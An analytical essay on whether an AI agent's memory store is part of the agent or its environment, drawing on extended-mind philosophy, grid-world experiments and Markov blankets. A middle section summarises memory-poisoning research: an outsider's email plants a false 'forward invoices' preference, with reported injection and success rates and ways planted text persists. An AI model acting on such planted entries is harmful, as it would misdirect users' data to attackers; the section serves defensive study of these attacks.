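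The last case is a store shared by several agents. Anthropic's developer guide *Using agent memory* explains that a session can use up to eight stores, each with either read-only or read-and-write access. One agent may be able to change a store that another can only read, so controllability depends on the agent. To stop agents from overwriting each other's changes, a program can make an update conditional on the entry still having the contents the program last read. Every change also creates a record of the new version, which Anthropic keeps for at least 30 days, even if someone deletes the entry.

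| Store | Who else can change it | Coupling to the agent | Side of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private notes | Nobody, if the developer leaves them alone | Tight for Memex, looser for plain facts | Agent |
| Memory the user can edit | The user | Fairly tight | Criteria conflict |
| Instruction file in a repository | Anyone who can change the project | Loose if several tools read it | Environment |
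| Store shared by several agents | Other agents and the developer | Depends on the design | Usually environment |

A shared store is usually part of the environment, but not always, because coupling can change what counts as one agent. Suppose ten copies of an assistant serve the same company and rely on a store built for them. If the copies and their store form one agent, a write by another copy is no longer outside interference, and the agent can control the store again. We make a similar assumption about private notes when we treat session 1 and session 2 as the same assistant.

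Sharing also causes problems that the two criteria don't capture. AAIF describes work by Margalit and colleagues, who list four: information leaks to agents that shouldn't have it, outdated facts spread, contradictions persist, and the record of where a fact came from gets lost. In their live service, the software that rejects duplicates could discard a correction before it reached the software that handles contradictions. With Acme, the store would then keep "email" because "telephone" looked too similar to an existing entry.

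### Where providers and surveys draw the line

The companies' documents frame memory inconsistently. Anthropic describes Claude Code's memory as notes that Claude writes for itself, which suggests that the memory belongs to the agent. But in Anthropic's service for running agents, each memory store appears as a folder, and the agent edits it with the same tools it uses for any other file. At that level, writing to memory is an ordinary action on the environment. Wang and colleagues similarly put Memex's memory operations in "the same decision space as environment tools".

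*MemOS* (2025) combines the two views. Its memory system is modelled on an operating system, with scheduling, version management and permissions for each unit of memory. These are the controls an administrator would want over a shared resource. But the paper also calls this system a "long-term cognitive structure", which sounds like part of a mind.

Surveys disagree more openly. One of those discussed earlier lists changes to a shared buffer among actions on the environment, while another puts reading and writing inside the agent's own loop. A survey by Zhou and colleagues, discussed in the blog post *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), takes a third approach. They describe memory as a burden that engineers have moved out of the model, much as a shopping list lets people recognise items instead of recalling them. The post calls the software around the model its "cognitive environment"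 and concludes that reliable agency comes from the model and this environment together. On that account, the store is outside the model but contributes to what the agent can do.

Some of the disagreement arises because the sources answer different questions. Anthropic's instructions to developers describe where the files are and who runs the operations. Sumers and colleagues ask what the memory does for the agent. AAIF mostly avoids the boundary between agent and environment and asks how much authority a stored text should have, which matters most when someone else may have written it.

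### Entries that outsiders put in

If an assistant saves what it learns from emails and web pages, an outsider can influence what it saves. Researchers call this memory poisoning. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email falsely stating that the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the false preference might forward every later one too.

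A planted entry has to get into the store, come back in a later session, and then affect what the assistant does. Studies count success at different steps, so their rates are hard to compare. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), for example, measures how often the planted instruction reaches the store and, among those cases, how often it affects a later response.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports figures for several of these steps. The researchers planted the target entry in the memory of two deployed assistants, ChatGPT and Claude, in 24 of 25 attempts each. In separate tests of agents that take actions, retrieval returned the planted entry for 94% to 98% of requests closely related to its subject and 13% to 18% of distant ones. When retrieved for a closely related request, the entry affected the agent's behaviour 60% to 89% of the time, depending on the model.

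Over the whole chain, the attack succeeded on 3% to 66% of closely related requests in those tests, and on 41% to 74% in tests of what a model says. It succeeded on at most 5% of distant requests. Imperfect retrieval limits planted notes as well as useful ones.

*MemPoison* (2026) reports tests of ten agents without defences. Poisoned memories moved the agents' responses towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases, although the same agents completed 91% to 97% of tasks correctly when their memories were clean. Entries from other agents or tools did more damage than those from users, which is a concern for shared stores.

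An older attack reportedly succeeded even more often. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites claimed success rates of over 95% for getting entries into memory and over 70% for changing behaviour on most datasets, but notes that the tests largely used idealised conditions.

Yang and colleagues compared five open-source memory systems, including Letta, the successor to MemGPT. They built 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, some of which began with dozens of earlier conversations. The attacker could only add text to one tool result in one session. All five systems were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. Adapting the text to each memory system raised the attack's success by roughly 2% to 31%.

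The researchers also tracked how the planted text survived. Sometimes the original entry stayed in the store and was retrieved later. In other cases the agent acted on it, and the record of that action became a new entry with the same instruction, so deleting the original would not be enough. The researchers counted only effects in later sessions to isolate what came through memory. They may not have isolated it fully, because the simulated inboxes and calendars also carried over between sessions. An agent that copied the planted text into its calendar could read it there again without using the memory system.

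### Trusting what the store returns

These results are a good reason to treat stored text as untrusted input. Saving a claim can make it look more reliable without making it more reliable, because a stranger's claim may come back labelled as the user's preference. AAIF recommends that a retrieved web page, or a note based on it, should not gain the authority of an approved instruction just because it has been stored.

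The assistant still has to act on some of its notes for them to be useful. If "Acme prefers email" turns out to be false, Acme gets one unwanted email. But the assistant should check with the user before acting on a note that changes where invoices go. Checking entries when the assistant reads them, as well as when it writes them, also helps. AAIF reports that filters applied only when entries are written can miss ones that look harmless but later cause trouble in combination with others.

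This caution seems natural if the store is part of the environment, since agents already have reasons to doubt what they read on web pages. But the fact that outsiders can tamper with a store doesn't show that it belongs to the environment, because the same reasoning would put a model's weights there too. Someone with access to the weight files can edit them, and someone who gets text into the training data can influence the weights. Text from a store may even end up in the weights, since OpenAI says it may use remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user's settings allow it.

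The reply seems right about the boundary, but it doesn't make the store more trustworthy. An attacker may be able to poison a store just by getting the assistant to read one document, whereas tampering with weights takes access to the files or to training. Weights are also easier to check. A company can compare a deployed model's weights with the released version, and any difference is a sign that something went wrong. A memory store is supposed to change every day, so a difference from yesterday's version could result from an attack or from a customer changing their preferred contact method.

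## Otto's notebook and a trail in a grid world

An assistant has good reason to doubt some of what its memory store returns. People rarely doubt their own memories in this way. Such trust plays a part in the argument that a written record can belong to someone's mind, which Clark and Chalmers (1998) make in *The extended mind*. Their example is two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art.

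Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the museum's address in it and walks there too. It seems clear that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what a stored memory does for her.

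Their general rule, now known as the parity principle, is that when part of the world does something we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking. Their first example is the video game Tetris, in which a player can rotate a falling shape in the imagination or press a button to rotate it on the screen. They cite measurements by Kirsh and Maglio showing that rotating a shape takes about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the time to select it, and about 1,000 in the imagination. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to make thinking easier.

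Saving a note about a customer is an epistemic action in this sense. Clark and Chalmers go further. They say that when a Scrabble player moves tiles around to look for words, the moving is part of thought and not action, which is close to the agent framing. They also conclude that Otto is best seen as a system made up of a body and a notebook, which would mean that he changes himself whenever he writes in the notebook.

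They then imagine a twin of Otto, identical from the skin inwards, whose notebook wrongly gives the address as 51st Street. They argue that Otto and his twin have different beliefs even though their brains are the same. Two copies of a language model with identical parameters would be in the same position if one had a note that Acme Corp prefers email and the other a note that it prefers the telephone.

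A common objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and learns the address when he looks. Clark answers in *Memento's Revenge* that nobody describes Inga as first believing that the address is in her memory and then retrieving it. Both simply use the information they have stored, and adding the extra step would complicate every explanation of what Otto does without improving it.

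Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant. He can easily get at the information in it. He automatically endorses what he reads there. He also consciously endorsed each entry previously, which is why it is in the notebook. They are unsure whether this last feature is necessary, because a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or tampering, and Clark's later list of conditions omits it. Clark judges that a book in his home library would fail the conditions, and so would Google on a phone, because people don't automatically trust what it returns.

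Otto's notebook doesn't have to be perfectly reliable to count as part of his memory. He doesn't have it in the shower, and somebody could steal it, but Inga can't consult her memory while she sleeps either, and a surgeon could tamper with her brain.

### The pencil and the mathematician

Adams and Aizawa begin *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4. They answer on Clark's behalf, "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." They call this the coupling-constitution fallacy, the mistake of inferring that one thing is part of another because the two are closely connected. The neurons that make a muscle contract, for instance, are connected to it but are not part of it. A person could always keep a rock at hand, use it often and trust it, and the rock would still not be a memory.

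The rock is a weak example, because Clark and Chalmers argue from what the notebook does for Otto, and a rock holds no information that could guide anyone. Adams and Aizawa also object, more deeply, that nobody can say whether a process outside the head is cognitive without first saying what makes any process cognitive. They admit that psychology has no settled answer, but propose that cognition consists of certain kinds of causal process involving non-derived content. The word "dog" has derived content, because its meaning comes from a convention among speakers. They argue that a thought about a dog doesn't get its meaning by convention, because people can't pick out a particular brain state and agree on what it will stand for. Otto's notebook contains only words, so its content is all derived. Adams and Aizawa accept that minds could extend into tools, and claim only that the evidence is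 against it in the human case.

Clark replies by imagining Martians who store pictures of printed words in their brains and read them later. The words get their meanings from convention, yet we would surely count the stored pictures as part of the Martians' memory. At most, he says, a stored item has to connect to states with non-derived content, and Otto's entries do that when Otto reads them.

For AI systems, the proposal would separate two kinds of memory. A saved note or a compaction summary gets its meaning from the conventions of English. Nobody agreed on what the numbers in an LSTM's hidden state or a Titans memory stand for, so their content, if they have any, isn't conventional in the same way. But Adams and Aizawa think content is non-derived only if there is some natural relation between a state and what it represents. If nothing in a language model has that relation, the model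 has no cognition for external memory to extend, and the debate about Otto doesn't apply to it.

Their other argument is that brains and tools work too differently for one science to cover both. Human recall follows patterns that notebooks don't share, such as better memory for the first and last items on a list. Clark answers that chemistry and geology also differ, yet geochemistry exists, and that the processes inside the brain may turn out to be just as mixed. Language models show a similar contrast. Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, cite evidence that models often miss facts in the middle of a long context, whereas a similarity search of a store doesn't depend on a fact's position. *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, a direct reply to Adams and Aizawa, attributes much of the dispute to the two sides' failure to understand each other.

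Rupert offers a rival account in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004). According to the hypothesis of embedded cognition, people rely on their surroundings heavily and in unexpected ways, but the person still does the thinking. Suppose someone wants to speak to a friend who is the only other living thing in the room. He only needs to look for signs of life, rather than compare everything in the room with a detailed mental picture of the friend. He relies on the room to save him work, but the room doesn't become part of his mind.

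Rupert adds that needing to know about one thing in order to understand another doesn't make the first part of the second. A historian of the German invasion of Poland needs to know about the German economy of the 1920s, which was not part of the invasion. If embedded and extended cognition explain the same findings, Rupert would keep the embedded account because it changes less of what we already think. Clark and Chalmers also appeal to simplicity, but they mean a simpler explanation of a single act, such as Otto's walk, while Rupert means fewer revisions to cognitive science.

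*Externalization in LLM Agents* compares memory to a shopping list. This comparison seems closer to Rupert's view than to Clark's, since a list can make a task easier without being part of a mind.

### Otto's conditions and a retrieval store

Khan and Lipizzi interpret constant availability and easy access mainly as speed. If memory may take up at most a share β of an agent's running time, each step of reasoning takes r seconds and each lookup takes c seconds, then the agent can afford

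f_max = (β / (1 − β)) × (r / c)

lookups per step. They set β to 0.1 and r to one second. A store in the same process as the agent, with a small local model to turn queries into vectors, takes about 0.12 milliseconds per lookup and allows about 950 lookups per step. A store in the cloud, with the vectors also computed over a network, takes about 312 milliseconds and allows 0.36. On their account, the first store is eligible to be the agent's working memory, and the second is a service that the agent consults.

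This is stricter than the original condition. Clark and Chalmers say that Lucy, whose biological memory is poorly connected to the rest of her mind, still believes what she can slowly recall. Khan and Lipizzi can allow for her by confining their claim to working memory, and they classify Otto's notebook, which takes seconds to consult, as long-term memory. But a model that took ten seconds per step could make 3.6 lookups from the same cloud store in that time, so slowing a model down would make more of its surroundings part of its working memory, a consequence Khan and Lipizzi accept.

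Even a fast store helps only if the model uses it. Khan and Lipizzi gave four models a six-turn task about a trip, with a context window too small to hold the five facts they would need. Without a store, the models recalled none of the facts. With one, they recalled between 3.6 and 4.8 on average, and every missing fact was in the store. The models had saved up to 17 items, but each searched the store only once per run and got back at most eight. Removing duplicate entries as they were written raised recall to between 4.8 and 5.0. Khan and Lipizzi still don't count this store as extended working memory, because consulting it was left to the model.

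In a second arrangement, a program checks the store before every action to see whether the agent has already taken an equivalent one. With a fixed time allowance for memory, the agents repeated none of 12 actions when the store was fast, and an average of 7.2 when each lookup took 110 milliseconds. The slow lookups didn't fit into the allowance, so the result depends on that limit as well as on the store. Since the program is what reliably consults the memory, only the model and the program together meet Otto's conditions here.

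*The Library Theorem* (2026) reaches a similar view of a language model with an indexed file system. The files serve the same function as a larger context window, so the parity principle applies, but only if the model consults them. A model that answers from its training without using the index gains nothing from it. ChatGPT, which doesn't search a user's history for every response, would meet this condition only some of the time.

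Automatic endorsement conflicts with the advice to treat stored text as untrusted. Clark's standard is that a person should find an entry about as trustworthy as a clear memory. The assistant should check a note about where invoices go before using it, so by this standard that note is a weaker candidate for part of the agent than the note about Acme's email preference, even if both are in the same file. Clark and Chalmers allow for this, since they expect the notion of belief to apply less clearly the more a case differs from Otto's. But this means that an engineer who makes an assistant more cautious about its notes also makes the notes less a part of the assistant.

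In *The World as Memory*, Upadhyaya argues that a code repository is a coding agent's version of Otto's notebook, since the agent can always read it, treats it as the source of truth, and can rely on the reviews and tests behind it. However, the code's developers, not the agent, endorsed most of it in the past. And the agent runs tests partly because the code may be wrong.

Past endorsement is the hardest condition to apply, since it is unclear what conscious endorsement would mean for a language model. A weaker version would require only that the agent itself decided to save the entry. That would exclude memories written by a background process, corrections made by the user, and instructions planted by an attacker. But it would also make the model's approval the thing that turns text into memory, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model and its store are equal parts of one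 mind. Without the condition, a planted instruction becomes one of the assistant's own memories as soon as the assistant trusts it. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry someone else had put in his notebook, and leave the question open.

### Artifacts and the folded page

Martin and colleagues apply the functional-role test by measuring how much a learner's surroundings can reduce the internal memory it needs. Their learners have only ordinary movement and sight, without the explicit bit that the cart could set and clear.

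Their central term is the artifact. An observation o is an artifact of a different observation o′ if an agent that observes o must have observed o′ earlier. In their example, Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. When she later sees the folded page, she can be certain that she once saw it unfolded. (Strictly, the artifact is the sight of the folded page and not the page itself.)

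The Artifact Reduction Theorem shows that a history containing an artifact includes an observation that it doesn't need. Let H be the history, H′ the same history with the earlier observation o′ removed, and O_{t+1} the next observation. Then

I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H′)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing helps to predict another. To prove this, Martin and colleagues divide the information in H into two parts:

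I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H′) + I(O_{t+1}; O_{t−k} | H′)

The last term measures what the removed observation, made k steps ago, adds to the rest of the history. It is zero because the artifact is still in H′ and guarantees what that observation was. Alice can therefore forget that she saw the page unfolded and predict what comes next just as well. If a history contains several artifacts that point to different earlier observations, she can forget all of those observations.

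The definition requires an artifact to show only that the earlier observation happened at some point, but the proof makes the slightly stronger assumption that the artifact also shows when it happened. If Alice might have folded the page on any of several days, the fold alone doesn't show which entry in her history she can delete.

The theorem concerns information, and a second definition connects it to a learner's size, or capacity, which Martin and colleagues measure by the number of weights the learner can adjust. In their experiments, a learner counts as externalising memory if it does at least as well with artifacts as a larger learner of the same design does without them. The paper's formal definition instead requires that no learner of the same size or smaller does as well without the artifacts. Their slides for a May 2026 talk combine the two requirements.

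### Learners in a grid

The experiments use a grid of 13 × 13 cells, each with its own faint pattern of black and white pixels. The learner sees the nine cells around it as an image of 24 × 24 pixels, but not the walls, the goal or its own position. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. After reaching the goal, it starts again from the same starting place. In some versions the image also shows a path or a set of landmarks.

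Martin and colleagues tried two learning methods, running each setting with 30 random starting points, or seeds. Linear Q-learning estimates the value of an action as a weighted sum of pixels, and they gave it between 16 and 576 weights per action. DQN estimates values with a neural network, and they used networks with two or three layers of 4 to 32 units each. The table gives the average total reward for linear Q-learning, where total reward is the number of times the learner reached the goal.

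| Visible in the grid | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path eight steps longer | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Misleading path | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
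| Learner's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

A learner that had 16 weights per action and could see the shortest path reached the goal more than three times as often as one with 64 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues conclude from this comparison that the smaller learner externalised at most 48 weights per action. But the smaller learner also did about as well as one with 400 weights and no path, so the size of the saving depends heavily on which learners one compares.

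The other artifacts had uneven effects. With linear learners, the longer path met the researchers' test in three cases, the misleading and random paths in two each, and the landmarks in one. With 16 weights, a random path or landmarks made almost no difference. With DQN, the longer path and the landmarks met the test in two cases each, the random path in one, and the misleading path in none. Even the shortest path helped DQN only modestly. A three-layer network with 16 units per layer scored 4,313 with the path, while one with 32 units per layer scored 4,179 without it, a difference of about one standard error.

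Following the random path doesn't lead to the goal, so Martin and colleagues take its effect as evidence that the learners weren't simply following paths. The effect probably arises because any fixed mark makes places easier to tell apart.

In the last experiment, the learner makes the marks itself. Each move adds eight pixels to a trail between the old cell and the new one, while pixels all over the grid disappear at random. At the published settings, a mark lasts about 140 steps on average. The rule does not clear the trail when an episode ends, so marks from one episode can apparently guide the next. This experiment used only linear Q-learning because DQN, which relearns from stored past experience, could not learn a good policy while the trail kept changing.

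The trail met the test at 256 weights. The learner with the trail reached the goal 7,599 times, compared with 6,434 times for a learner with 400 weights and no trail. This comparison is less convincing than it looks, because without a trail, the learner with 400 weights did worse than one with 256. The learner with the trail reached the goal 757 more times than the learner with 256 weights and no trail, a difference of about 1.4 standard errors. A learner with 576 weights and no trail did slightly better than the 256-weight learner with the trail. The slides from May 2026 claim only that the trail "approximately" satisfies the stricter definition.

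### What the capacity test measures

According to the slides, the reasoning behind the test is that reaching a goal takes a fixed amount of capacity, which can come only from the agent or the environment. So if an agent reaches the same goal with less capacity of its own, the environment must have supplied the rest.

The first premise is doubtful, because changing what a learner sees can change how much capacity the task takes. Martin and colleagues themselves explain that a visible shortest path allows a much simpler policy, in which a few pixels are enough to choose the right move. A signpost at every corner would have the same effect, and a better camera might too, though neither would record anything about the learner's past. The researchers drew the landmarks and the fixed paths, so only the fading trail records what the learner did.

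In the linear experiments, the researchers gave a learner fewer weights by showing it a smaller part of the image, so a learner with 16 weights received only the 4 × 4 pixels at the centre. About a tenth of the background pixels are black, so roughly 30 of the 169 cells would look completely blank to it. Without a path, it may fail because it can't see enough to tell places apart rather than because it can't remember enough. DQN received the whole image at every network size, so it is the cleaner test, but its results were weaker.

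The grid without a path doesn't quite match the formal control either, which is a copy of the environment in which no observation guarantees an earlier one. Every episode starts in the same place, so any view that differs from the starting view guarantees that the learner saw the starting view earlier. Even the empty grid therefore contains artifacts under a literal reading of the definition. The experiments compare a grid with helpful marks to a grid without them.

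Martin and colleagues also check their artifacts against the philosopher Michaelian's criteria for external memory, which they take from a summary based on work by Sims and Kiverstein. A memory should bring more benefit than burden, it should be open to change, and some process should select what is relevant. Sims and Kiverstein used these criteria to argue that slime mould trails are a form of external memory. In the grid, the extra reward shows that the marks are worth having, and learning selects which of them matter, but only the fading trail is open to change. Martin and colleagues respond that the criteria may need refining, since fixed marks also helped and reading so seems more basic than writing, but one could equally conclude that the fixed marks are not memory.

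For AI agents, the most useful point about the trail may be that nobody trained the learner to leave it. Every move left a mark, whether or not the mark would help, and the learner was rewarded only for reaching the goal. So, as with SumOne's summaries, the marks' later usefulness is weak evidence that the learner planned ahead.

The experiments support the claim that an environment can perform some of the functions of memory, though the evidence is stronger for marks that someone else made than for marks the learner made. Rupert could accept that claim as readily as Clark, because embedded cognition also predicts that good surroundings reduce what an agent has to do internally. A store can therefore pass the functional-role test and still be outside the agent. Khan and Lipizzi concede in their answer to Adams and Aizawa that no measurement of speed or reliability can show that a store is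 part of a cognitive process, and that their own claim holds only for readers who already define working memory by what it does. The embedded and extended accounts both predict that the assistant in the two-session example has a 90% chance of guessing Acme's preference after it saves the note, and they differ only on whether saving the note changed the assistant.

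## Drawing a Markov blanket around a model and its store

Some philosophers and neuroscientists hope to use probability theory to find where a mind ends. Their main tool is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that statistically separates one part of a system from the rest. The statistical-separation test involves drawing a blanket around an agent and checking which side its store is on.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988 for work on Bayesian networks, which are graphs without loops in which an arrow runs from each variable to those that depend on it directly. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement, and movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. John, a neighbour, phones the owner when he hears the alarm, but he has tinnitus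 and sometimes phones when it hasn't rung. Anyone who knows the state of the alarm and of John's tinnitus can ignore the rest of the network when predicting whether he will phone.

Those two variables are the Markov blanket of John's call. For any set of variables I, the rule is

blanket(I) = parents(I) ∪ children(I) ∪ co-parents(I)

leaving out the members of I itself. Parents have arrows into I, children receive arrows from it, and co-parents are the other parents of its children. The blanket of movement therefore contains the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is there because it is a rival explanation. If the alarm rang and there was no surge, movement becomes more likely. Once we know the blanket, the inside and the outside are independent:

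p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

Pearl called any set with this property a "blanket" and the smallest one a "Markov boundary", but many authors now call the smallest set the blanket.

### Three blankets for one note

We can model the two-session example as a small Bayesian network. Its variables are the weights W, the customer's preference X, the decisions D1 and D2, the note M, and the rewards U1 and U2. We have to imagine W varying between trained copies of the assistant, because a constant can't have a statistical relationship with anything. W has arrows to both decisions. D1 and X determine the note, and the note affects D2. U1 depends on D1, and U2 depends on D2 and X.

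If the inside is W, D1 and D2, its children are M, U1 and U2. M, the note, is also a parent, because the assistant writes it in session 1 and reads it in session 2. X is a co-parent because it helps determine both M and U2. The blanket is therefore X, M, U1 and U2.

If M is also inside, X becomes a parent and U1 and U2 are still children, so the blanket is X, U1 and U2. Both calculations are correct. We have to specify what is inside before the rule can give a boundary, so we can't use it to choose between the two framings.

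None of these seven variables lies beyond either blanket, so to show the separation we add an eighth, L, the quality of the customer's phone line, which affects only X. Half of all lines are bad. Customers with a bad line prefer email 90% of the time, and those with a good line 10% of the time. If the assistant saves its note, the chance that it will guess email rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 when we learn that the line is bad. But once we know that the customer prefers email, the chance is 0.9 whether the line is good or bad.

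A more detailed graph gives a third answer. Let A be the text of the write request and R the text that the store returns. The assistant now affects M only through A, and M affects the assistant only through R, so M falls outside the blanket.

| Inside | How the graph treats reading and writing | Blanket | Position of the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, D1, D2 | Direct arrows | X, M, U1, U2 | On the blanket |
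| W, D1, D2, M | Direct arrows | X, U1, U2 | Inside |
| W, D1, D2 | Separate variables A and R | X, A, R, U1, U2 | Outside |

The assistant and its file are the same in every row.

### From a statistical tool to the edge of a living thing

The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave blankets a larger role in his free energy principle, a mathematical account of how things persist. In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) define a thing by its blanket. They argue that anything that maintains a steady state while exchanging energy with its surroundings behaves as if it were making inferences about those surroundings.

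Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which external but not internal states can influence, and active states, which internal but not external states can influence. In a bacterium, the cell surface is sensory and the filaments beneath it are active. *Answering Schrödinger's question* extends the idea to carefully chosen nodes of the World Wide Web, and *Markov blankets in the brain* cautions that a blanket need not be a physical boundary.

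Friston's best-known demonstration, from 2013, is a simulated soup of particles. He took the eight most densely connected particles as the internal states, then found their parents, children and co-parents, which formed a ring around the eight, much like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that a ring is expected because most forces in the soup act only at short range. They also note that Friston counted electrochemical connections but ignored the Newtonian forces, and that a different threshold for what counts as a connection would have produced a different graph.

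A note that both the assistant and a user can edit directly doesn't fit Friston's categories well. It can't be sensory because the assistant influences it, and it can't be active or internal because the user does too. It can still be external if the write request is an active state and the returned text is a sensory one, as in the table's last row. A private note could be internal, active or external. These results resemble those from asking who controls the store, but we needed to know who could write to it to draw the graph.

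### Two definitions that come apart

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found that Friston's papers define a Markov blanket in two ways. The first definition requires that internal and external states affect each other only through the blanket. The second requires that, in the long run, internal and external states are statistically independent given the blanket's current state. They prove that neither condition implies the other.

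Memory is an informal example of how this can happen. Suppose a recurrent policy learned an hour ago that Acme prefers email and still has this in its hidden state, but its current inputs and outputs have nothing to do with Acme. The hidden state and Acme's preference don't influence each other directly, but they still match, and those inputs and outputs don't explain why. This will often be true of agents that remember things.

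Biehl and colleagues also construct counterexamples to the original theorem linking blankets to inference, but leave open whether a better version could be proved. Friston and colleagues accept that the two conditions are independent in general. They reply that the principle applies only when both hold, and that in those cases the statistical separation arises from sparse connections. They admit that early papers didn't make this explicit and call much of the critique "completely understandable".

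Researchers then disagreed about how common such blankets are. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) argues that the absence of direct links doesn't guarantee a blanket in systems out of equilibrium. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) defends the idea by arguing that blankets are rare in small systems but present in essentially all large ones. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) adds that the chance of finding a blanket between subsets of a system approaches 1 as the system grows, though these are "soft" blankets that let some influence through.

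This defence may save the principle, but it makes blankets less useful for locating an agent. If nearly every large system has a blanket, then the model probably has one, and so does the model together with its store, and perhaps the whole company with its customers.

### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish a Pearl blanket, the original statistical tool, from a Friston blanket, a supposed boundary in the world. They argue that mathematics alone can't show that a blanket in a graph corresponds to a real boundary. Showing this requires extra assumptions, and any interesting conclusions may come entirely from those assumptions.

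They illustrate this with the knee-jerk reflex. A patient's leg moves if the brain sends a command to neurons in the spine or if a doctor taps the knee with a hammer. The hammer is therefore a co-parent of the command and belongs to its blanket, though nobody would call it part of the patient's senses or muscles. Likewise, Acme's preference in the two-session example is on all three blankets, even though it is a fact about a customer.

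The blanket also depends on which variables the graph includes. The hammer strikes a tendon, not the spine, so a more detailed graph would move the hammer off the blanket, just as adding A and R moved the note. Bruineberg and colleagues cite Anderson's argument that looking for the cause closest to the brain leads to the chemicals at the nearest synapse. For a language model, the same search would go past the store and the context window and end at the numbers entering the network's first layer.

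*The empire strikes back* (2021) presents the two kinds of blanket as one construct in two settings, static statistics and systems that change over time. It also defends an instrumentalist reading, on which blankets are only useful modelling tools. In his commentary, Friston agrees that both are ordinary Markov blankets, but says the free energy principle does use them to describe what exists. Bruineberg and colleagues maintain in their response that a Friston blanket requires conditions that Pearl's definition doesn't, such as the sparse connections. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), Seth, Korbak and Tschantz prefer a continuum between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real.

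The instrumentalist reading seems the safest for AI systems. An engineer can draw whichever blanket helps with a particular question, but can't then cite the blanket as evidence that the store belongs to the agent.

### Clark and Hohwy on where the mind ends

Philosophers have used Markov blankets to defend opposite views of where the mind ends. Hohwy identifies the agent with the states inside the blanket. The agent has no direct access to the world beyond the blanket and has to infer it from what reaches its senses. If the blanket breaks down, the agent ceases to exist. On this view, Otto's notebook is a hidden cause that Otto has to make inferences about. A model's saved note would be one too, which fits the advice to treat retrieved text as untrusted.

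Clark, who argued for Otto's extended mind, accepts that a blanket indicates some kind of boundary, but he holds that such boundaries can change over time and that a system can have several at once. *The Markov blankets of life* similarly describes blankets nested inside larger blankets. An assistant could then have one boundary around its network and another around the network and its store, and both framings would describe something real. This view seems reasonable, but accepting it means giving up on finding a single place where the agent ends.

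The dispute is therefore about which blanket matters. *Multiscale integration*, which looks for a position beyond both sides, presents blankets as a principled account of what does and doesn't constitute a system. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that someone must first justify choosing one model over another. They also discuss Hohwy's suggestion of picking the system that minimises the most free energy, roughly the one that best avoids surprising states. But this description fits too many things, including the Watt governor, a mechanical device that regulates an engine's speed.

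### Choosing by self-prediction

*The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) instead proposes that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. It distinguishes organismal, colonial and driven forms of individuality, which differ in how much they depend on the environment and how much information they inherit.

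*A coarse-graining account of individuality* describes a procedure that takes every way of dividing a set of variables into a system and an environment, and scores each division by how well the system's earlier state predicts its later one. There are 2ⁿ − 2 divisions of n variables, so seven variables allow 126 and 30 allow more than a billion. Unlike the blanket rule, this procedure doesn't require anyone to say in advance which variables are inside the system.

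Let S be the system's state now, S′ its later state and E the environment's state now. The information they give about the system's future splits into two parts:

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S)

The first term is the information we get from the system's own state, and the second is the information the environment adds. Suppose the assistant has saved its note and the context has cleared, and we want to predict its guess in session 2. If the system is the model alone, the first term is zero, because nothing in the model distinguishes this customer from any other. The guess matches the note 90% of the time, so the note, as part of the environment, adds about 0.53 bits. If the note is part of the system, those 0.53 bits move to the first term and the environment adds nothing.

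This doesn't establish the agent framing, because the customer's actual preference always matches the note and so predicts the guess equally well. A system made of the model and the customer's preference would get the same score. To tell the two systems apart, someone would have to intervene by changing the note but not the preference. In *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), Btesh, Bramley and Lagnado similarly complain that the flexible definition of Friston blankets obscures the difference between observational and interventional inference.

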